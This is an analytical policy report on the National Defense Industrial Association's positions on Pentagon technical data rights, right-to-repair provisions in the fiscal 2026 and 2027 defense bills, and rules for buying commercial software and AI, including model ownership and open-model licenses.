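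The main weakness of data-as-a-service is that access can fail when the military needs it most. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, warned that troops in the field might be unable to reach the data during a war, or that the vendor might go out of business. Virginia Burger, a POGO analyst and former Marine captain, said connecting to the service could reveal a unit's position. A contract could reduce these risks by requiring offline copies and putting a full set in escrow, although the arrangement would then be more like an ordinary purchase. The Pentagon's acquisition chief, Michael Duffey, called data-as-a-service "innovative" but said officials were still looking for the right balance.

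On November 5, Warren wrote to Norquist and accused NDIA of protecting the profits of large contractors. She noted that 339 small businesses had urged Congress to pass the repair language. She also cited a September GAO report on data rights in five major weapon programs. Maintainers of the F/A-18 fighter had failed to obtain the data rights for some radio-frequency cables, so they had to wait for the manufacturer and take cables from grounded aircraft. Crews working on Virginia-class submarines also took parts from other boats. In another case, repairs to a hydraulic motor were delayed for two and a half weeks until a large contractor was free to watch a different company do them.

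These examples show the harm that missing data can do, but they don't show how often it happens or that the Senate's language was the best remedy. The 339 businesses also have their own interests. Many companies in the Specialty Equipment Market Association, which backed the bill, make aftermarket parts and would gain customers if the Pentagon could share designs. Their support shows that some small firms would benefit, but it doesn't address NDIA's argument about firms that invent the original technology.

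Warren had stronger evidence that voluntary negotiation often fails. In a Pentagon data call for fiscal 2022, nearly half of the respondents found that companies' prices for data, software or the associated licenses were not fair and reasonable. Warren also asked NDIA to tell her by November 19 whether it had polled its members on the right to repair, and which of them would stop selling to the Pentagon. A specific answer to the second question would have helped NDIA's case more than another general warning about innovation.

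Congress left the repair mandates out of the final act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The act instead contained a milder measure, Section 805, which required the Pentagon to identify where it lacked enough technical data and to negotiate with contractors to fill the gaps. It also required a digital system to track the data and check whether contractors were complying with their contracts. This outcome was close to what industry had wanted, but NDIA was one of dozens of groups pressing for it, and its contribution can't be separated from theirs.

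### The fiscal 2027 proposals

The next year, supporters dropped the requirement that companies hand over repair data and proposed instead to give the Pentagon broader rights in whatever data and software companies deliver. The House Armed Services Committee adopted a repair amendment in June 2026, and Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) lists it among the successes of Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican.

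According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), House Section 861 covers all technical data and software under Pentagon contracts, while Senate Section 804 covers only purchases of noncommercial products and services. If the navigation company also sold its unit to commercial drone operators, the Senate version would probably not affect its rights, but the House version would still require proof.

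On June 3, manufacturers' groups sent a letter opposing the House amendment, but NDIA did not sign it. On September 1, NDIA joined 14 other associations in a letter opposing both sections, as well as Section 5811, a proposal in a package of amendments to the Senate bill.

The associations first argued that government purpose rights go far beyond what repairs require. The Pentagon could use these rights to hold a competition for new products or to set up another production line. The associations added that the Pentagon already receives service manuals, troubleshooting guides and parts lists with unlimited rights.

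The associations are right about the breadth of the license. A mechanic who is replacing a circuit board doesn't need permission to have a rival manufacture the whole navigation unit. But repair and manufacturing are much harder to separate than the associations suggest. If the supplier no longer makes a broken part, the repair may mean making a new one. At a convention in October 2025, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll held up a fin for a Black Hawk helicopter's external fuel tank, for which the vendor charges $14,000. CSIS's *Who Controls the Wrench* describes how an Army team took 43 days to scan the fin, reverse-engineer it and print a prototype. Warren put the Army's cost at $3,000. With the drawings, the team could presumably have skipped much of that work.

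The distinction is even harder to draw for software. A service manual isn't enough to fix a fault in the navigation unit's core. An engineer needs the source code, and a competitor would need the same code to build a similar product. The associations' argument is therefore strongest for routine hardware maintenance and quite weak for code.

Congress could write a narrower rule that let the Pentagon share data and code for repairs and spare parts but not for competing new products. Goodlander's House proposal has a clause close to this. It would allow the release of manufacturing data for operation, maintenance, installation or training in wartime or contingency operations, if the original supplier couldn't meet the military's needs. The Pentagon would hardly need that clause if it already held government purpose rights in all manufacturing data, which the associations say the bills are meant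 to give it. It is therefore unclear how far the House proposal reaches.

The associations' second argument was that the default would drive companies away. They were most concerned about start-ups and small firms that depend on a single proprietary technology. A company might refuse to sell to the Pentagon, or might offer it an older version of the product. The associations also pointed out that, under existing rules, commercial companies don't have to keep the cost records that the bills would require.

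The problem with records is the most convincing part of this argument, especially against the House version. Goodlander's proposal would also treat all the affected data as carrying government purpose rights if a contractor made any of certain mistakes, including submitting an incomplete assertion list, with noncommercial items critical to readiness. That is a severe penalty when, as NDIA complained in March, the Pentagon hasn't explained what a complete list looks like.

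The associations, however, did not estimate how many companies would leave, and their warning does not separate the risk to a company's commercial sales from the risk to its Pentagon sales. Government purpose rights would not let a rival sell the navigation company's code to commercial customers, although the company might reasonably worry about leaks. The more direct threat is to its future Pentagon sales, because a competitor could use the code to bid for the next contract. Allowing that competition is one of the main reasons for the proposal.

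Supporters expect the change to bring in new suppliers. Operation and maintenance can account for as much as 70 percent of a weapon program's total cost, and GAO has reported that contractors sometimes bid low to win the profitable support work later. Broader rights would let other firms compete for that work. Warren cites a Pentagon review in which almost half of respondents said that resolving disagreements over licenses had made competitive hardware purchases possible. The change would probably attract more companies that repair and modify equipment but deter some from risking their own best technology on a military contract. Neither side has produced good evidence on which effect would be larger.

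Under Section 5811, if a contracting officer ruled that a contractor had failed to deliver data, the government could ask a federal district court to order delivery before the contractor had appealed. Warren cites a 2017 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, which found that contractors had refused to hand over data their contracts required. A faster remedy would help in such cases. The associations objected that the contracting officer belongs to one side of the dispute, and that a court might order a lead contractor to deliver a subcontractor's data without permission. They also noted that the government has said it can already seek such orders. Their concern about timing is reasonable, because a competitor that has read the data will still know what it contains even if the contractor wins its appeal. A court could limit the damage by allowing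 only government staff to receive the data until the appeal is over.

The associations asked Congress to remove all three sections and give Section 805 time to work. They also welcomed a House plan, which Field describes as voluntary, for an ombudsman to help settle intellectual property disputes. An ombudsman could help resolve honest disagreements faster, but a company with no competitors would have little reason to lower its price. Section 805 has a similar weakness because it requires the Pentagon to negotiate, and the contractor has most of the bargaining power once the military depends on its product.

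The White House has avoided choosing between the two sides. In the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), released on July 21, the administration welcomed the intent of the repair language but wanted to refine it to also protect companies' "intellectual capital".

The House passed its bill the next day by 216 votes to 212. The Senate had failed on July 14 to get enough votes to take up its own version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). On September 18, POGO (2026) reported that negotiators were about to start combining the two bills and might work from the Senate committee's text without a vote by the full Senate. That text includes Section 804, but the negotiators would have to add Section 5811. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*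 (2026) to both committees in early October. On October 28, Jovovic (2026), in *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate*, still described the dispute as one for lawmakers to settle.

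## Buying AI and commercial technology

Companies that sell software to the public usually use standard terms that cover what customers may do with the product, what happens to their data and how much the company will pay if something goes wrong. The Pentagon normally accepts these terms, but the exceptions leave a lot of room for dispute. NDIA wants officials to dispute the terms less, particularly when they buy AI.

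### The case for commercial terms

In its July 2024 submission to the Pentagon on AI, NDIA argued mainly on grounds of cost. It pointed out that many newcomers to defense are small and have already paid to write their terms, and said they "are likely to walk away" if the Pentagon makes them negotiate again. NDIA (2025) repeated the request in comments on the White House's planned AI Action Plan and tied it to the existing federal rule on commercial software licenses.

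The argument is strong for a $20,000 subscription, since a few weeks of legal work could wipe out the seller's profit, but weaker for software that a weapon depends on. Standard terms often let a supplier change or withdraw a product at short notice, which would inconvenience an office but could endanger a crew that has trained with it. NDIA did not say how many companies had walked away or which terms had led them to do so.

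In House testimony on February 26, 2025, Norquist also asked Congress to give traditional contractors "the same streamlined system" that it was designing to attract newcomers. Otherwise, he argued, newcomers would see that success would eventually "graduate" them into the slow, costly system that established contractors face.

The headline of a same-day report by Bertuca (2025), *Defense industry advocates look to protect legacy companies from high-tech disruptors*, presented this as a defense of established firms. The argument can protect those firms and still be reasonable, because a company deciding whether to build a military product will consider the rules it will face in ten years as well as those on its first contract.

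But the reason for exempting newcomers doesn't fully apply to established firms. A newcomer often sells something that already has a market price, while an established contractor may be the only possible supplier of a fighter's engine. In that case, the government has no market price for comparison and relies on the contractor's certified cost data. Congress could instead apply the lighter rules wherever competition or a commercial market sets the price, whoever the seller is. That would meet much of Norquist's request while keeping the checks on monopolies.

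The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) also asked for a "level playing field" and cautioned Congress against favoring any type of business. NDIA made the point again in *Vital Signs 2026*, where Stewart reported that companies that pay for all their own research gave much the same survey answers as companies that recover part of the cost from the government, and warned against an artificial divide between them. But their shared complaints don't show that the same exemptions would be safe for both.

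### The 2025 reform bills

Congress was then considering two large reform bills. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote the FoRGED Act, and the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee introduced the SPEED Act. According to a comparison in War on the Rocks, SPEED extended its reforms to all companies, which some people saw as friendlier to "primes", the large lead contractors. FoRGED put more emphasis on commercial firms and nontraditional contractors, which have done little or no work under the full defense cost-accounting rules.

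SPEED was therefore closer to what Norquist had asked for, but that doesn't show that NDIA backed it. The June 2025 slides by Seeds list work on FoRGED with two goals, "reform defense acquisition" and "reduce barriers to entry", which almost anyone in the debate could have shared. NDIA appears to have released no public letter on the text of either bill. Breaking Defense's *Senate NDAA to keep acquisition reform provisions boosting nontraditional defense firms* reported that Wicker planned to fold FoRGED into the Senate's defense bill, with changes meant to ease the prime contractors' concerns. Large contractors evidently had some influence, though they may not have exercised it through NDIA.

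The fiscal 2026 NDAA includes provisions that help both groups. According to King & Spalding's *FY 2026 NDAA* (2026), a program office that decides no suitable commercial product exists must now document that finding and get senior approval. Congress also raised the threshold for certified cost data to $10 million, for contracts awarded after June 30, 2026, and the threshold for full cost-accounting coverage to $100 million. The higher thresholds help any company whose contracts now fall below them.

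Other relief went only to nontraditional contractors. The law firm Haynes Boone described exemptions for them from the government's cost principles, its cost-data law and other requirements. In *FY2026 NDAA*, the law firm Polsinelli called the act one of the most contractor-friendly in decades for commercial and nontraditional companies.

Norquist's graduation problem therefore remains, but companies should face it later. A company loses its nontraditional status when it does work under full cost-accounting coverage, which used to start at $50 million. Once regulations put the higher threshold into effect, a growing company could win an $80 million contract and keep its exemptions.

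### Rules for AI

The 2024 submission is NDIA's most detailed statement on AI. In it, NDIA called the lack of policy guidelines the greatest challenge to adoption and asked the Pentagon for clear "guardrails", so that companies could pursue any approach the Pentagon had not prohibited. NDIA also wanted a voluntary approach to risk based on specific uses. The same image-recognition model might sort photographs of worn parts or help choose targets, and a single rule for the model would be too strict for the first job or too loose for the second.

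The Pentagon can have both guardrails and voluntary rules if it bans some uses of AI and only advises on the rest. But the riskiest permitted uses would then fall under voluntary rules, and those are where a company in a hurry has the most reason to skip a test. NDIA did not say how the Pentagon should handle those uses.

In its submission, NDIA asked for clearer rules on when high-risk uses need a responsible human "in the loop". It also recommended a human "over the loop" to keep AI in weapons within humanitarian law. "In the loop" usually means that a person approves each action, and "over the loop" that a person supervises and can intervene. NDIA did not choose between the two, though the difference matters a great deal when a system acts in milliseconds.

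On testing, NDIA wanted a standard framework for independent verification. Its best example was the X-62A, a test aircraft that AI agents flew in mock combat against a crewed F-16. The project used run-time assurance, in which a separate safety system monitors the AI and steps in if it is about to break a set limit, so testers don't have to predict everything the AI might do. The method suits limits that engineers can measure, such as altitude or distance from another aircraft. It would help much less with a model that writes intelligence summaries, because no simple instrument can detect a misleading paragraph.

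NDIA also asked the government to disclose when it uses AI to write a solicitation or judge bids. The request is modest and fair, since a losing bidder would struggle to challenge a mistake made by AI without knowing that AI was used.

NDIA asked the federal government to consider how differing state laws affect the AI it buys and "whether preemption is needed", that is, whether federal law should override them. The Trump administration later went much further. KPMG's *AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that called for replacing conflicting state laws with a single federal approach, with exceptions for matters such as child safety and states' own purchasing. In spring 2026 the administration also proposed national standards that would override state laws, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, and Other Developments* (2026).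 NDIA's question was too tentative to count as support for either step.

Congress acted on part of the request on testing. According to King & Spalding's summary, Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act requires a Pentagon team to assess AI models, including commercial ones, and create a framework for evaluating them. The team would be independent of the supplier but still part of the department that wants to use the product.

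Congress was stricter on foreign models than NDIA had wanted. In March 2025, NDIA urged agencies not to ban new models by default and to move from "AI Can't Be Trusted" to "AI Must Be Used". It accepted that some foreign models might be unsuitable for government systems but thought security controls could manage many of the risks. Section 1532 bars contractors from using AI in their Pentagon work if it comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek or from companies linked to its owner. The defense secretary can grant waivers case by case.

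### Who owns a trained model

An AI model contains a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. The model therefore depends on both the training data and the developer's work. The Pentagon's data rights rules are poorly suited to this because they treat each part of a product separately and assign rights based mainly on who paid to develop it.

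NDIA wanted contracts to settle who owns mixed government and company data, and how it can be used, before work begins. It suggested that companies could keep owning the resulting models, with licenses that reflected the value of both the government's data and the private investment. But if the Air Force supplies ten years of maintenance records and a company supplies $5 million of engineering, neither side can easily say what share of the model it contributed. The Air Force could get a rough answer by asking bidders for two prices, one with broad government rights and one with narrow rights.

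A harder question in the submission was who could use a model trained on several contractors' restricted data. Suppose three companies make an aircraft's engine, radar and landing gear. Each has delivered manufacturing data under limited rights, so the Air Force generally can't give it to another company. Air Force staff then train a model on all three sets, at government expense, to help engineers design replacement parts.

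| Use of the model | If only the funding of the model counts | If the limits on the data carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force engineers use it internally | Allowed | Allowed |
| The engine company uses it to redesign a part | Allowed | Needs consent from the radar and landing-gear companies |
| The Air Force gives it to a fourth company to improve | Allowed | Needs consent from all three companies |

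Neither approach works well. If only funding determines the rights to a model, the Air Force could pass a trade secret to a rival by training a model on it and sharing the model. If the limits on the data carry over to the model, the landing-gear company could stop the Air Force from sharing a model that taxpayers paid for, even if the company's drawings made up only 1 percent of the training data.

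NDIA leaned toward the second approach. It asked the government to recognize the rights attached to both the embedded data and the model, and argued that a trained model has "a perfect memory" of everything it has processed. That is an exaggeration, because models don't usually keep a complete copy of their training data, though they can reproduce some of it, especially passages that appear often. Testers could check how much this model reveals by prompting it for dimensions from the restricted drawings.

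The Air Force could avoid much of the problem by leaving those drawings out of the training data. The model would instead look them up in a separate store that checks each user's permissions, so an engineer from the engine company would see only engine drawings. But the model could not then learn from patterns across all three sets.

NDIA also noted that it was unclear whether copyright law treats a trained model as a derivative of the works used to train it. It asked the Pentagon to protect contractors from copyright claims over training data, especially data that the government supplies. Under the law NDIA cited, when a contractor infringes a copyright for the government and with its consent, the owner can sue only the government, and only for compensation. This is fair if the government chose the data, but if the contractor collected it, the same protection would let the contractor choose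 carelessly while taxpayers paid the compensation.

NDIA asked who would be liable if an AI system wrote a faulty repair procedure that damaged equipment or injured someone, but it gave no answer. Suppose the procedure gives the wrong torque for a bolt. The mistake might come from an outdated government manual, from poor testing by the developer, or from an official who approved the procedure without checking it. A contract could make each side responsible for the step it controls. NDIA also asked that contractors be free to add disclaimers and limit their liability for training data. That might suit the case of the outdated manual, but a broad disclaimer would give the developer less reason to test.

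Congress has only partly addressed data rights in AI contracts. Section 6602(d) of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act requires model contract terms on AI data rights for the intelligence agencies, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The provision does not cover ordinary Pentagon purchases.

### Computing power, data and open models

The 2024 submission warned that large technology companies could buy up scarce chips and leave defense contractors short. NDIA wanted the Pentagon to keep chips available to contractors and to secure enough cloud capacity for unclassified, secret and top-secret work. It also wanted companies to have access to secure clouds without first holding a government contract, because a company may need that access to build the product that would win it a contract. The drawback is that more companies would be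 using the Pentagon's secure systems with no program office supervising them.

NDIA's requests on data partly conflict. It asked the Pentagon to store all the data its systems generate, during development and in use, and make it available to defense companies. It also criticized the Pentagon's "take-all" approach to intellectual property and wanted stronger protection for company data. These requests conflict little for some records, such as the military's own supply orders. But a test of one company's missile seeker produces government data that may also reveal how the seeker works. A rival would want the Pentagon to release that data, while the manufacturer would want it kept secret. NDIA represents both kinds of company and offered no way to choose between them. Releasing only summary results would protect the manufacturer, but developers who train AI usually need the raw signals.

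Open models, whose weights anyone can download, raise a similar conflict. NDIA complained that the licenses for all the major commercial ones prohibited defense use, and asked the Pentagon to negotiate with the developers to remove the restriction. But a ban on military use is also a commercial term, and the developer may care about it more than any payment clause. NDIA's members object to these licenses as customers, though they are mostly sellers when they ask the Pentagon to accept standard terms.

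NDIA could reply that a large AI developer has the resources to negotiate, while a small supplier doesn't, and that the developer is still free to refuse. That distinction is sensible, but it requires officials to judge some commercial terms case by case, which NDIA wanted them to do less often.

The complaint about licenses is now out of date, and it was too broad even in 2024. The French company Mistral had already released models under the Apache 2.0 license, which does not prohibit military use. Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024, yet NDIA repeated the complaint almost word for word the following March. OpenAI released open models under the Apache license in August 2025. NDIA's other criticism still applies. Many developers who call their models open don't publish the training data, which makes hidden flaws harder to trace.

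NDIA also asked the Pentagon to assess whether it should build its own foundation models and share them with contractors. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular jobs. NDIA argued that commercial models and restricted open ones made the Pentagon too dependent on others. Government models would reduce that dependence, but the Pentagon would have to spend heavily again each time commercial models improved. In 2025 NDIA suggested a smaller effort, in which a government office would quickly recreate open models with standard security controls.

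### New rules in 2026

In 2024 NDIA thought that AI might be "over-promising and under-delivering". It compared the hype to early promises about self-driving cars and suggested teams of people and machines as an interim step. AI has advanced a long way since then, most obviously in programming, and the Pentagon's policy now assumes that developers will use it. An instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 calls AI-assisted development "a significant force multiplier" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

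Under the instruction, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and put it through the same reviews and security tests as human-written code. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Teams must record which models and significant datasets they used. Pentagon offices must set risk requirements for each use.

Several of these rules resemble NDIA's requests from 2024. NDIA asked then for use-specific rules and warned that attackers could hide malicious instructions in AI coding tools, but many security specialists were recommending the same precautions. NDIA is not known to have responded to the instruction, which also leaves its question about liability unresolved. The instruction holds developers "fully accountable" for code they produce with AI, but adds that using AI does not relieve the developer or the government of responsibility,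 so contracts still have to divide the cost of a failure.

The General Services Administration (GSA) has proposed terms that clash more directly with NDIA's views. In March 2026 it published a draft clause for AI sold through its Schedules, which are standing contracts that the Pentagon can also use. According to Wiley Rein's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), the draft made no reference to suppliers' commercial terms. The government would own its data and any custom developments under the contract. The supplier would keep technology it already had or developed independently, but could not use government data to train or improve its AI. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) added that the clause would override commercial license terms on AI that the government had already accepted.

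The ban on training closely matches the protection NDIA wanted for its members, who feared that a shared model could reveal one company's secrets to another. Government ownership of custom developments conflicts with NDIA's suggestion that industry own the models. A supplier that adapts its model for one agency might have to build the same feature again for the next customer, or charge the agency more.

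GSA postponed the clause after industry asked for more time, then issued a new draft in June that focused on large language models, the kind behind chatbots. It took comments until August 3 (Edwards, 2026, *GSA Seeks Comments on Draft AI Data Safeguarding Clause*). Among other trade groups, NetChoice (2026), which represents internet companies, argued that the first draft discarded "established commercial norms", and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement addressed the second in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). There is no known NDIA comment on either draft. Stewart's summary of *Vital Signs 2026* calls for "prudent policies" on AI but lists no specific AI recommendations.

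NDIA also appears to have stayed out of the year's biggest dispute over commercial AI terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been negotiating terms of use with the Pentagon. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) traced the breakdown of those talks to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After the Pentagon's deadline passed without an agreement, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon had formally labeled the company a supply chain risk, which could force other contractors to stop using Claude. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

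NDIA's members had an obvious interest in the outcome, but NDIA has no known statement on it. Its earlier case for commercial terms would support accepting a supplier's limits on military use, while its earlier complaint about open models would support negotiating to remove them. NDIA did not say in either case what the Pentagon should do if the supplier refuses to remove them.
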